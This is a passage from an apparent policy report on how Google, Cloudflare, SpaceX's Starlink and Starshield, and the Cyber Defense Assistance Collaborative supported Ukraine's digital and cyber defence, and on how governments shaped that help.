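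The 2022 change looks more like an exception for one war than a rule other governments could rely on. Google wrote it in general terms, but named the beneficiaries in the same announcement and didn't indicate how another government might show that its circumstances were urgent enough. A ministry with a less popular cause would have to persuade Google, probably during an attack.

If Google refused the ministry free protection, the ministry could still pay for something similar. In *How to protect your site from DDoS attacks*, Howard and Saltonstall (2024) explain how to set up the same defences as an ordinary Google Cloud customer, which they say takes a few minutes. The website can stay on a server anywhere. A government left out of Project Shield would therefore have to spend money and some staff time, unless Google refused its business altogether. That might matter little to a rich country,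 but a poor one may have neither the budget nor the engineers to spare during an attack.

Google also benefits from the free service. It acknowledged in 2016 that early users had taught it how DDoS attacks happen and how to improve its defences. Lerner and Perskaas's account of the Krebs attack also served as an advertisement, because it pointed out that any Google Cloud customer could use the tools that saved his site. Project Shield probably costs Google much less than helping to run a ministry's computers would, which makes it easier to keep offering it for years.

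### Cloudflare's outside partners

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, opened a free programme called Project Galileo in June 2014, when Google still limited Project Shield to invited testers. Ten years later, it had more than 2,600 recipients, all of them independent journalists or non-profit organisations.

Cloudflare has admitted that Project Galileo "was born out of a mistake". In 2014 its free service did not include defence against DDoS attacks, according to Cloudflare's *Celebrating 10 years of Project Galileo*. When a non-paying customer came under a very heavy attack, Cloudflare stopped carrying the site's traffic to protect its own network. Customers could therefore lose the service when they most needed it, much as Krebs did two years later with a different company.

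Cloudflare asks civil society organisations to help identify the sites that should qualify. At one count it had 54 of these partners, and it has said their involvement helps keep approvals neutral. Cloudflare's *Celebrating 11 years of Project Galileo's global impact* describes one of them, the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese group that works on digital rights and civic technology.

Taking advice from outside groups, as Cloudflare does, has advantages over leaving the decision to a company's own reviewers. A local group is more likely to know whether a small newspaper is genuine or a front for a political party. Outside advice may also reassure applicants who distrust an American company's motives. Google was open to that suspicion because Cohen had worked for the State Department before he ran Jigsaw, and Fortune called him an important bridge between Google and the government. However,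 Cloudflare chooses its partners, and digital rights groups have their own opinions about who deserves protection.

The method would be much less useful for deciding which governments to protect. A company can identify a foreign ministry without a local expert, but deciding whether to take that government's side for free is difficult. A human rights group that vouched for a state at war would risk its independence. Cloudflare, which stayed in Russia after the invasion, designed Project Galileo for people who often need protection from governments.

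### Switching off the traffic map

Google limited what people could do with Google Maps, rather than who could use it, when it temporarily switched off live traffic data for Ukraine and hid information about how busy places were. It announced both changes on 1 March 2022, after consulting several sources on the ground, including local authorities, and gave the safety of local people as its reason.

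Both drivers and armies could use the traffic layer, a dual-use problem that Project Shield does not have. Google reviews applicants to Project Shield, but it could not review everyone who opened the map, so it removed the traffic layer. This was quick and required no judgment about individual users, but people trying to leave a city could no longer use it to see which roads were blocked.

A restriction like this can treat all users alike and still favour one side. The local authorities Google consulted were presumably Ukrainian, and the change was meant to protect their population. Nine days later, at the Ukrainian government's request, Google began sending air raid alerts to Android phones in Ukraine, using warnings the government supplied.

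## Starlink: where the service works and for what use

SpaceX can control Starlink closely because every terminal relies on the company's satellites whenever it is in use. The company has used that control against Russian soldiers, but it has also limited what Ukraine can do with the service. In October 2026, a new limit disrupted the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down other drones. President Trump and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, both denied ordering it.

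### How SpaceX can refuse service

A Starlink terminal is a portable dish that exchanges data with satellites passing overhead. The network has more than 11,000 satellites, according to *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (The Indian Express, 2026). It can serve a terminal only after identifying it and determining its approximate location.

SpaceX can therefore refuse service by place, using geofencing to cut off terminals beyond a boundary. This works well along a national border but badly at a front line, where Ukrainian and Russian terminals may be a few kilometres apart and the boundary moves whenever one army advances. To cut off only one army's terminals there, SpaceX has to refuse service by device, checking each terminal's identifiers against a list.

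Restricting what Starlink is used for is harder than restricting where it works. SpaceX can forbid attacks in its terms of service, but it cannot easily tell what a terminal is being used for, so it has relied on the terminal's speed as a clue. A terminal moving at 200 kilometres an hour over a battlefield is probably attached to a drone, but its speed doesn't show whether that drone is about to hit a supply truck or intercept another drone heading for Kyiv.

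### The first terminals

On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations. Musk answered about ten and a half hours later that the service was active in Ukraine and more terminals were on the way. A truckload arrived on 28 February.

SpaceX had been preparing to offer service in Ukraine before this exchange, though the exchange looked spontaneous. That March, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had been working with Ukraine for several weeks as part of its European expansion and was waiting for final approval. Schroeder quotes her describing Fedorov's tweet as that approval: "That was the letter from the minister. It was a tweet." Fedorov's deputy, Alex Bornyakov, recalled that their office had been unable to get a meeting with Musk before the invasion. Both accounts can be true if SpaceX's staff were dealing with other officials.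 Fedorov's post probably saved some days of paperwork, but SpaceX was already willing to provide the service.

The arrangement began informally, with a tweet and a reply that did not specify where the service would work, whether soldiers could use it to attack, or who would pay after the first few months.

### Sevastopol and Kherson

The best-known refusal concerned Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in occupied Crimea. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives had lost their connection as they approached the fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it.

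Isaacson accepted this and corrected his account. He wrote that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea, and asked Musk to extend it when they found that it didn't. The University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war*, an article about a study of technology companies in Ukraine, still repeats his first version, stating that Musk "chose to turn off coverage over Crimea".

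Musk stopped the raid in both versions, but through different kinds of power. A supplier that declines to extend its service leaves the customer where it was, while one that cuts service during an operation can strand people who planned around it. Musk's stated reason was fear of "a major act of war". Keir Giles of Chatham House, writing in the Taipei Times, thought this would be little comfort to Ukrainians, who were facing such acts from Russia every day. Musk was judging the risk of escalation, which governments usually do with help from intelligence services and diplomats.

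If the reports about Kherson are right, Musk cut a working service there. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he ordered the cut in late September 2022, as Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south. It cited three people familiar with the command, which Musk gave to a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices, according to Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), which carried the Reuters text. Brovko, summarising the investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, wrote that the engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). The outage also disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav.

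Two years earlier, Giles had attributed similar failures to a less deliberate cause, geofencing. In October 2022, Ukrainian troops found that Starlink stopped working as they entered land they had just liberated. If SpaceX had drawn its boundary along the old front line, soldiers who advanced past it would have lost service without anyone ordering a shutdown. That could explain some of the outages that autumn, but not engineers deactivating terminals that were already working.

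Reuters specifies the place, the month and the chain of command, but all three of its sources are anonymous and the public has not seen the order. The Sevastopol refusal is better established because Musk has acknowledged it.

### Limits on drones

In February 2023 SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink to control Ukrainian drones. Shotwell defended the decision at a conference in Washington. She said that SpaceX had been glad to keep Ukraine connected but had never intended Starlink to be a weapon, and that the Ukrainians had used it in ways no agreement covered. She did not object to soldiers talking to each other over Starlink.

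The distinction is hard to apply in practice. An artillery unit receiving a target's coordinates over Starlink and a pilot using it to steer a drone into the same target are both communicating, but Shotwell's rule allowed only the first use. SpaceX had business reasons to limit military use, since it sells Starlink to civilians around the world and military use may make its satellites lawful targets. Yet it set this limit a year into the war, when Ukrainian units had already built their methods around the service.

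Despite the limits, Ukraine was using Starlink to guide many of its medium-range attack drones by 2026, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* It also used Starlink for large six-rotor drones that drop supplies to soldiers at the front, according to a Reuters report carried by The Free Press Journal, *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. Musk still holds that offensive use breaks the rules, but SpaceX must have tolerated a great deal of it, which left Ukraine relying on a permission the company could withdraw at any time.

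### Who paid

In April 2022 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced that it and SpaceX had delivered 5,000 terminals. SpaceX had donated most of them and USAID had bought the rest. Other governments and private donors paid for more. Each terminal also needs a monthly subscription, and SpaceX said it was covering much of that cost.

In September 2022 SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon asking it to take over paying for Starlink in Ukraine. CNN reported in October that the company had estimated the cost at more than $120 million for the rest of the year and almost $400 million for the following twelve months. After heavy public criticism, Musk announced that SpaceX would keep paying and withdrew the request.

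SpaceX's request to be relieved of the cost was reasonable. Microsoft was giving Ukraine services that cost it relatively little, while SpaceX had to supply equipment and satellite capacity that it could have sold to others. But the timing was bad for Ukraine's confidence because, whatever the cause, Ukrainian troops lost their connections at the front within a few weeks of the request.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract with SpaceX to supply Starlink to Ukraine. For security reasons, it withheld the terms, including how much it was paying and which areas the service would cover. The contract gave SpaceX a paying customer with far more influence than Ukraine, and it made Ukraine dependent on Washington as well as on SpaceX.

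### Keeping Russian soldiers off the network

American sanctions forbid the sale of Starlink to Russia, and SpaceX does not offer service there, but Russian troops have obtained terminals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports emerged in 2024 that terminals were reaching them through third countries and were registered to front men. The soldiers used the terminals for internet access at the front and to relay pictures from drones.

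At the end of 2025 Russian forces began attaching Starlink terminals to their drones. Ukraine usually stops a drone by jamming its GPS and radio signals, and a satellite link gets around both. These drones could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, dates the turning point to 26 January 2026, when one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. The next day Russian drones, reportedly carrying Starlink, hit a civilian train in the Kharkiv region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026).

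SpaceX could not simply geofence the occupied territories, because Ukraine's own drones were flying there. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* explains that service remained active in much of that territory partly at Ukraine's request. As a temporary measure requested by Kyiv, SpaceX cut off any terminal moving faster than 75 kilometres an hour. The limit relied on Russian drones flying faster than Ukrainian ones.

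Ukraine and SpaceX then replaced it with a whitelist. Ukraine decides which terminals are on the list, and SpaceX blocks all others. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said SpaceX had agreed to the whitelist within 48 hours. The Cabinet passed a resolution to create the list, and its rules took effect on 2 February. Civilians register their terminals at post offices and public service centres, while businesses and the security services have separate channels. Army units enter theirs in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, as Eurocom's *Блокада на Starlink за Русия* (2026) reported.

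The mass disconnection came on 5 February. Russian military bloggers confirmed it, and one of them, Boris Rozhin, admitted there were no alternatives for now (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called it a catastrophe for the enemy and claimed that assaults had stopped in many areas. Ukrainian commanders at the front were more cautious. One told the Kyiv Independent that assaults had slowed but not stopped, and another had noticed no difference. A drone operator expected the measure to gain Ukraine "a few weeks".

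Some Ukrainian units lost their connections too, mostly because they had not registered terminals they had acquired privately. Tetiana Chornovol, an officer, wrote that two of her combat positions lost communication until her unit brought in another system. Ukraine had about 30,000 Starlink systems in use, by one estimate given to Euromaidan Press, and had only days to list them.

The whitelist is the clearest case in the war of a company and a state making such a decision together. Each needed the other, because SpaceX did not know which terminals belonged to Ukrainian soldiers and Ukraine could not disconnect anyone. American sanctions already required SpaceX to ban Russian use, so enforcing the ban did not require it to choose sides in any new way.

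A whitelist can't exclude terminals that the enemy manages to register, and Khimich reports that a Russian agent registered more than 1,000. He argues that a service on sale to millions of civilians can never reliably exclude soldiers, so governments have to restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse. The new system also made Ukraine more dependent on SpaceX in one respect, because a terminal that used to work unless the company blocked it now works only as long as the company honours Ukraine's list.

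### The slowdown of October 2026

Starshield is SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces, and the Pentagon is its largest buyer. It carries data over Starlink's satellites, with dedicated equipment and extra security for some customers. Ukrainian drone units had reason to prefer it because ordinary Starlink terminals worked on drones only up to 160 kilometres an hour, as a source in the armed forces told Ukrainska Pravda, while Starshield worked at higher speeds.

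On 13 and 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units found that Starshield was also failing above 160 kilometres an hour. Beskrestnov, now advising President Zelensky, wrote that nobody had warned them and that several missions had failed as a result. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) describes a commander's video of two drones losing their connection as they climbed. Some units reported losing the connection for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour.

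The speed limit affected defence as well as attack. An interceptor has to fly faster than the drone it is chasing, and Russia was sending jet-powered drones. To keep up with them, a pilot had to exceed the limit and lose the interceptor. Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that both services were again working above 400 kilometres an hour, two days after Trump had declared the problem solved.

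The slowdown came during a dispute over oil. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for high energy prices before the November elections and wanted Ukraine to stop. The Financial Times reported that American officials had threatened to withhold weapons and intelligence unless Ukraine ended the attacks. The drones hitting the refineries did not use Starlink, which does not work in Russia, so the slowdown could not have stopped them directly. If the slowdown was connected to the dispute, someone was using Starlink to pressure Ukraine into ending the refinery attacks.

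### Who gave the order

Musk replied on 14 October to a post in which Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, thanked him and asked for the limit to be lifted. Musk wrote that Starshield belongs to the US government, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. He said that SpaceX owns and controls Starlink, which customers may use only for civilian or defensive purposes. UNN published the full statement in *Restrictions on the speed of the Starshield system*.

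Reuters reported soon afterwards that the order had come from inside the White House. Two American officials and a Western one said the Pentagon's leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but they did not say who had made the decision. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. The White House did not answer when asked about other members of the administration. Trump told reporters, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." He also denied that the United States had imposed any limits, Cybernews reported.

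The Wall Street Journal reported instead that Musk had personally ordered the slowdown. Some administration officials gave the same account, and one told CNN that "Elon did it unilaterally". But SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the White House gave the order, according to a CNN source quoted in Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied that the administration was involved.

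The two newspaper accounts could both be true, since somebody in the White House could have asked for the slowdown and Musk could have passed the order to his engineers. The senior official's denial covers only the president himself, and would be accurate if an aide had made the request. Trump's broader denial, Rubio's denial and the claim that Musk acted alone cannot be true if the request came from the White House. All of these people have an interest in who takes the blame, and nobody has published the order or the message to the Pentagon.

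In November, Zelensky said that Starshield was again failing above about 160 kilometres an hour, this time only over occupied territory, and that such a limit amounted to partly accepting that the land was not Ukraine's. SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed technical problems. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington, replied that tests in several areas had given the same result five days in a row, according to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*. It would be unusual for a technical fault to begin at one speed and stop at the old front line, but Ukraine has not published the tests.

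### What the contract changed

SpaceX still seems to decide where ordinary Starlink works and for what use, despite the government's contract. Musk claims this control, and Rubio agreed that Ukraine's access to the commercial service was a matter for the company. Ukraine can remove a terminal from the whitelist but cannot keep one connected if SpaceX objects.

Washington seems to have a say over extending Starlink's use to new territory. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that, according to Zelensky, his defence ministry sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence over Russian territory. In 2022, Ukraine had taken its request about Sevastopol to Musk.

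If Musk describes Starshield correctly, an elected government now makes the decisions he used to make himself, which is what many critics of the Sevastopol refusal wanted. This would not necessarily make Ukraine's access more secure, because a president can use it as a bargaining tool. SpaceX also still runs the satellites, so its engineers can presumably slow the service with or without a lawful order. The contract may forbid this, but its terms are secret.

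Even Congress has had trouble finding out. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, asked Musk on 20 November whether SpaceX had acted alone or on an official's instructions. He said his committee could not authorise money for systems "that the government will not fully control". His staff had repeatedly asked for a briefing but received no substantive response. Senators gave SpaceX until 30 November to answer questions of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026).

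Himes's threat to withhold money is serious, but carrying it out could hurt American forces, which also rely on SpaceX's systems. Foreign governments may find it easier to use other providers. Taiwan has already avoided relying on Starlink. House members from Silicon Valley warned the White House of the commercial risk on 23 October, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They wrote that customers abroad should conclude from the slowdown that American technology is at best unreliable and at worst open to arbitrary government interference.

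## The Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative

Ukraine had no good substitute for Starlink, but dozens of companies could supply it with security software, threat intelligence and training. The difficulty in 2022 was matching those companies with the Ukrainian organisations that needed their help. The Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a volunteer group of Western security firms, began doing this within weeks of the invasion.

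Its founders, Greg Rattray and Matthew Murray, were former American officials who already knew Ukraine's cyber agencies. Rattray, a retired Air Force colonel, had also run information security at JPMorgan Chase. According to CRDF Global (2022), a non-profit in Arlington, Virginia, the two men had been working with it to help Ukraine write its first national cybersecurity strategy. After the invasion, they asked people they knew in the industry for help. CRDF Global became the group's host in November 2022 and announced a grant from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder.

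Some of the early help was unsolicited. Russian hackers had been trying for years to get into the systems of Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company. The World (2022) reported that Mandiant, a security firm now owned by Google, offered to search Naftogaz's networks for intruders free of charge, and that the executives could hardly believe their luck. The report described the companies in the group as joining the conflict "without a pretense of neutrality", although Microsoft had once claimed neutrality for the whole industry.

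### From request to delivery

The founders first asked the leaders of Ukraine's National Cybersecurity Coordination Center what would be useful immediately, then asked companies what they would give away outside their normal sales channels. *The Cyber Defense Assistance Imperative* (Rattray, Brown and Moore, 2023) describes the procedure that grew out of these conversations. The paper, published by the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, is an insiders' account, since Rattray founded the group and Brown took part in it.

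A state-owned power company that wanted software to detect intruders on its staff's computers could ask CDAC for it, because CRDF Global describes the group as serving ministries and state-owned organisations. The request would normally reach CDAC through a "hub partner", a Ukrainian organisation that passed on needs and knew whom to contact at the recipient. Volunteers would help make the request more specific.

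Donors could not always check how urgently help was needed. *Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity* (Axon, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University interview study, found that donors often did not know what tools Ukrainian organisations already had or what they needed first. This added to the wasted effort of the early months, and some tools that companies sent did not work with existing systems.

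Employees of the participating companies discussed requests several times a week to find a supplier for each. A company that agreed to help provided the licence itself and was responsible for following technology export rules. Volunteers could help the recipient configure the software and train its staff. Some projects took months, such as setting up a security operations centre to monitor an organisation's networks for attacks.

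Threat intelligence needed a different arrangement, because several companies might report the same attack to the same agency. CDAC worked with Mandiant, Recorded Future, ThreatQuotient and the Cyber Threat Alliance to build a platform that removes duplicate reports, then ranks and distributes the rest. CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, also contributes. One provider pointed out that Ukrainians still had to get approval, talk to their teams and install the technology to receive the reports, "all during an active war".

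Follow-up was the weakest part of the process. CDAC keeps a tracker meant to record what each recipient asked for, when it arrived, who supplied it and whether anyone is using it. In *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (March 2025), Rattray and Lee called this work unfunded and "anemic". Some companies were reluctant to disclose what they had given, and many recipients had no time to report back. Leadership changes at Ukrainian organisations also slowed coordination and made donors more hesitant. As the war went on, licences that companies had intended as one-off gifts came up for renewal.

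### Scale, money and slowdown

A CDAC representative said in May 2024 that the group had helped arrange $20–30 million in assistance, according to Schroeder. But a CDAC presentation in November 2023 had already put the figure above $30 million. By October 2024 the group's tracker recorded more than $40 million in assistance from 32 companies to 25 Ukrainian organisations, including over 2,600 instances of security tools and over 1,600 training credits or sessions. The estimates are not fully consistent, perhaps because donated software has no obvious price.

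Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, says it gave Ukraine more than $10 million of help by the end of 2023 and another $13 million in 2024. If CDAC's total includes all of that, Recorded Future supplied about half of it. Microsoft alone had committed more than $400 million through 2023, far more than CDAC's total. The World counted Microsoft among CDAC's companies, but Rattray and Lee list Microsoft's cloud services and Cloudflare's DDoS protection as help given outside CDAC.

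The group never had enough money to hire the staff it needed. Volunteers did much of the coordination on top of their normal jobs, across time zones and languages. In a May 2025 interview that Schroeder cites, CDAC said the lack of funding for dedicated staff, or for meeting requests directly, had "severely hampered" it. An expert who helped distribute the aid was frustrated that the sums on offer were sometimes only a couple of hundred thousand dollars, when securing a whole country would take hundreds of millions.

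In early 2023 Ukrainian organisations were asking for more help than CDAC could arrange. Two years later, companies were mostly maintaining what they had already provided, and new requests and projects had fallen sharply. Schroeder gives three reasons for the decline, based on what Ukrainian and CDAC representatives said. Requests had become more specific, which made an intermediary less useful. Companies had built their own relationships in Ukraine and no longer needed introductions. Both CDAC and the companies willing to help were short of money.

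Rattray and Lee agree that a shortage of money contributed to the slowdown, but they also cite fatigue among the companies, Ukraine's success in defending itself, a belief that Russian hackers were ineffective, and uncertainty about whether the help worked. Some of the slowdown was therefore a sign of success, and a coordinator that introduces a ministry to the right company should expect to hear from both less often. But a shortage of money can also reduce requests, because organisations stop asking for things they don't expect to get.

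### How to measure the help

CDAC tried to address the uncertainty by working with a team of students at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Cyber Defense Assistance* (Lin, Reyna and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people, including CDAC staff, providers and Ukrainian coordinators, and on a review of existing ways of evaluating foreign aid and cybersecurity. It proposes 33 indicators under five headings: operational success, efficiency, strategic planning, friction and sustainability. An evaluator would start with operational success and efficiency early in a war, then add strategic planning, and later friction and sustainability, as the assistance became established.

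A direct indicator is something an evaluator can count or time. For protection against DDoS attacks, the framework uses the number of attacks stopped after the recipient got the new tools and the average response time. A proxy indicator is a survey answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The relevance of threat intelligence has only a proxy indicator, the recipient's rating, because there is no simple way to measure it directly. For software that protects individual computers, evaluators would combine the recipient's rating with the number of threats blocked and the time an intruder stays undetected.

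The framework also measures how widely survey answers differ. If half the respondents choose 2 and half choose 5, the average is a respectable 3.5, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.5. A standard deviation above 1.5 counts as significant disagreement, and evaluators should follow up to find out why.

These indicators can show whether a recipient's security changed, but are much worse at showing why. A power company that blocks more malware after receiving new software may be better protected or may be facing more attacks. Fewer break-ins could mean that the software worked or that the hackers had switched to other targets. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing each organisation with its own past, which does not separate these explanations. A comparison with similar organisations that received no help would be more informative, but Lin and colleagues considered randomised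 trials unworkable in a war zone.

The surveys are also biased toward favorable answers. One expert told the students that Ukrainians who received something useless would probably not say so, to avoid discouraging other donors. Providers have a reason to be positive too, since success in Ukraine helps them sell their products. Automatic reports from the software would be more reliable, but government and military recipients often can't share them.

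The students published a method, illustrated with made-up scores, and recommended a pilot test. They also wrote that CDAC could not prove its value without money to collect data, and that donors would not provide the money without that proof. Nearly a year later, Rattray and Lee still listed the uncertain impact of the help among the reasons for the slowdown.

### Did private help make a difference?

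Rattray and colleagues were confident in February 2023 that the help was working. Beecroft (2022) had been more cautious a few months earlier in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*. He found that outside help had increased Ukraine's capabilities, but that the people involved were "not declaring victory".

The Oxford study is more independent of CDAC, although it also relies on people connected with the aid. In May and June 2023, Axon and colleagues spoke to 12 experts from companies, governments and think tanks in interviews and two roundtables. None of the 12 was Ukrainian, a limitation Axon and colleagues acknowledge. The experts credited the help with strengthening Ukraine's defences, but gave several reasons why Ukraine might have done well with less of it.

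One possible explanation is that Ukraine was prepared. It had faced serious Russian cyberattacks for years, and a large attack on state bodies in January 2022 gave it a final chance to practice its response. Brooks also stresses the work done before the invasion, including by the Cyber Command team. Another possible explanation is that Russia attacked less effectively than people had feared. Experts disagree on whether it held back its best weapons, preferred spying and propaganda to disruption, or had prepared badly.

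Ukraine's figures for cyber incidents are consistent with all of these explanations. Its cyber agency recorded 2,194 incidents in 2022, of which 1,048 were major or critical. In 2023 it recorded 2,554, but only 367 were major or critical, so their share fell from 48% to 14%. Either better defences or a Russian decision to spend less effort on destruction would produce that pattern.

In December 2023, Russian hackers who had spent months inside the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecoms operator, cut off phone and internet service for millions of people and disrupted air raid sirens and banks. A year later, another attack took state registers offline. These attacks count against the idea that Russia was simply incapable, and they show that important targets were still exposed after nearly two years of foreign help.

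The explanations can also be true together. Axon and colleagues suggest that the lack of advanced attacks at the start gave Ukraine and its helpers time to strengthen the country's defences. Because of its earlier experience, Ukraine also had trained people who could use what the companies sent. On this view, the help mattered partly because Ukraine was prepared and Russia was slow, and it might have achieved much less in a country without those advantages.

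The case for private help is strongest for cloud services. Cloud companies, which had an interest in saying so, told the Oxford researchers that moving data abroad had been essential. But a copy abroad is safe from missiles however skilled Russia's hackers are. Amazon and Microsoft provided most of that help on their own, outside CDAC. The value of CDAC's licences and intelligence reports is much harder to judge. They very likely helped some organisations find intruders sooner, but nobody has shown how many attacks they stopped or how much worse Ukraine would have fared without them.

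Researchers have since consulted more Ukrainians. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), published by NATO CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, draws on interviews and surveys with 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations in government, the armed forces, business and civil society. It attributes the country's resilience to four connected pillars and puts the Ukrainian government's own innovation first. This helps correct donors' accounts, though Ukrainian officials, like donors, have reason to emphasise their own part.

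### Who chose the recipients

As a group, CDAC promised to provide only defensive help, which made companies more willing to join and let Ukraine know it would have to look elsewhere for help with attacks. CDAC also concentrated on government bodies and critical infrastructure, which ruled out most private businesses and individuals.

CDAC does not seem to have had a common rule for deciding whom to help first. Rattray and Lee recommend that a country seeking help draw up a single ranked list of its needs, but say the urgency of the early war made this impossible in Ukraine. Ukrainian organisations instead approached overlapping groups of donors, sometimes with conflicting lists. CDAC's arrangements were "non-binding and voluntary", so each company could refuse any request.

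Pooling still affected companies' choices in practice. A company working alone saw only the requests that reached it, while one in CDAC could see what others were offering and avoid some duplication. Ukrainian hub partners also gained influence because they decided which needs to pass on and whom to introduce. This was probably better than leaving foreign firms to guess, but it favoured organisations with good connections. One provider said the group's success depended above all on trust between "specific individuals", not necessarily between organisations.

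CDAC's dependence on personal ties also makes it difficult to copy. Some of the relationships behind the help to Ukraine went back to 2013. CRDF Global has said it hopes to take its model to other regions, but in March 2025 Rattray and Lee discussed Moldova, Poland, the Baltic states, Taiwan and the Philippines only as places that might need it. They advised companies and potential recipients to start joint exercises before a war begins, coordinated by a group such as CDAC if someone would fund the work.

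## What governments asked for, paid for and coordinated

A company acts unilaterally if it decides to help without a government asking it to, paying it or arranging the delivery. By that standard, no company acted wholly unilaterally in Ukraine, because Ukraine's government constantly asked for help. It is harder to say how much the companies' home governments, especially the United States, shaped what they did.

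### What Washington did

American officials were working on Ukraine's networks before most of the free help began. The Cyber Command team left shortly before the invasion, but American teams also searched for Russian intruders afterward, according to Schroeder. American agencies shared intelligence about Russian hackers, and in July 2022 CISA and its Ukrainian counterpart agreed to expand their cooperation.

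USAID ran a programme to protect Ukraine's critical infrastructure. It aimed to improve the conditions for cybersecurity work, train specialists and help Ukrainian security firms find customers. Axon and colleagues contrast programmes like this, which try to build lasting skills, with donated licences that fill a gap for a fixed period. USAID and the Pentagon also paid for part of Ukraine's Starlink supply.

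Government help mattered most when equipment had to enter Ukraine. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, designed a switch that kept substations on the power grid synchronised when Russian jamming blocked their GPS signals. Its employees came up with the project but had no way to get the switches to the grid operator, Ukrenergo. Someone phoned an American official, who found room for the first batch on a cargo shipment to Poland. From there the switches travelled by train, and Ukrenergo's engineers installed them. People involved told Schroeder that the partnership with the government had been important.

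This shows that the American government was active and in touch with the companies. Microsoft, for example, was sharing information with American officials within four days of the invasion. But none of these programmes involved an official telling a company which Ukrainian ministry to protect.

### Where the companies were on their own

The strongest evidence that companies acted alone is that governments weren't ready to hire them. Experts interviewed by Axon and colleagues said that many governments had no way to hire a company quickly for emergency cyber defence, and that some companies couldn't sign contracts quickly either. Officials had to choose between a fast, flexible contract and competitive bidding that would show taxpayers they were getting value for money. Some firms started work without a contract.

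On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine allowed officials to skip the usual purchasing rules when necessary. Four months later it tightened the rules again by making its online procurement platform compulsory.

In the first year and a half after the invasion, the United States allocated $113 billion in response. More than half went to the Defense Department and about a third to USAID. One technology executive told Schroeder that Washington gave little attention to digital aid and preferred humanitarian and traditional military assistance. Schroeder thinks this was probably deliberate, because the United States was far ahead in conventional aid and wanted European governments and companies to take the lead on technology.

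Digital aid was probably a small part of the $113 billion, but its share is unknown. Schroeder found published breakdowns for tanks and air defence systems but very little on the kind or amount of digital aid. An executive whose company was giving services away also had reason to notice what the government was not buying.

The companies took on legal risk as well as expense. A security firm working inside a ministry's network needs permission to be there and a promise that the ministry won't sue if something breaks. Government representatives told Axon and colleagues that in past cases they had tried to negotiate such protection for all the suppliers they hired, but this was not always feasible. Companies often had to arrange it with the host government themselves.

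In February 2023, DFRLab called on the American government to issue a directive assuring companies that their cyber and technical aid to Ukraine was legal. It also wanted the government to set up a task force to track what companies had given, and to provide more logistical and financial help. Almost three years later, Schroeder still found that uncertainty about international law, cyber norms and export controls could delay or discourage private help. A directive could have settled some questions of American law, but Russia could still have treated a company as an enemy.

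Governments offered insurance mainly to investors. The World Bank's insurance arm guaranteed $9.1 million for an industrial park in Lviv, and an American development agency announced $357 million of political risk insurance in June 2024. Such insurance is much less useful to a company lending analysts to a ministry than to one building something in Ukraine.

### Why companies praised Britain

Industry experts told Schroeder that Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office was very good at getting private help into Ukraine. One reason was that British aid money came with fewer restrictions separating civilian from military purposes. The same security software can protect a hospital or an army headquarters, so an official with strictly civilian money may have to turn down a useful project or find a colleague with a different budget. Britain's aid spending watchdog also found that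 this flexibility let the Foreign Office adapt as the war changed.

Axon and colleagues add, without singling out Britain, that some donor governments moved faster because they already trusted the companies. People who had worked in both government and industry knew how each operated, so projects could start without long negotiations. The praise for the Foreign Office comes from firms that wanted a fast and flexible partner, and it does not show that the money was well spent.

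### The Tallinn Mechanism

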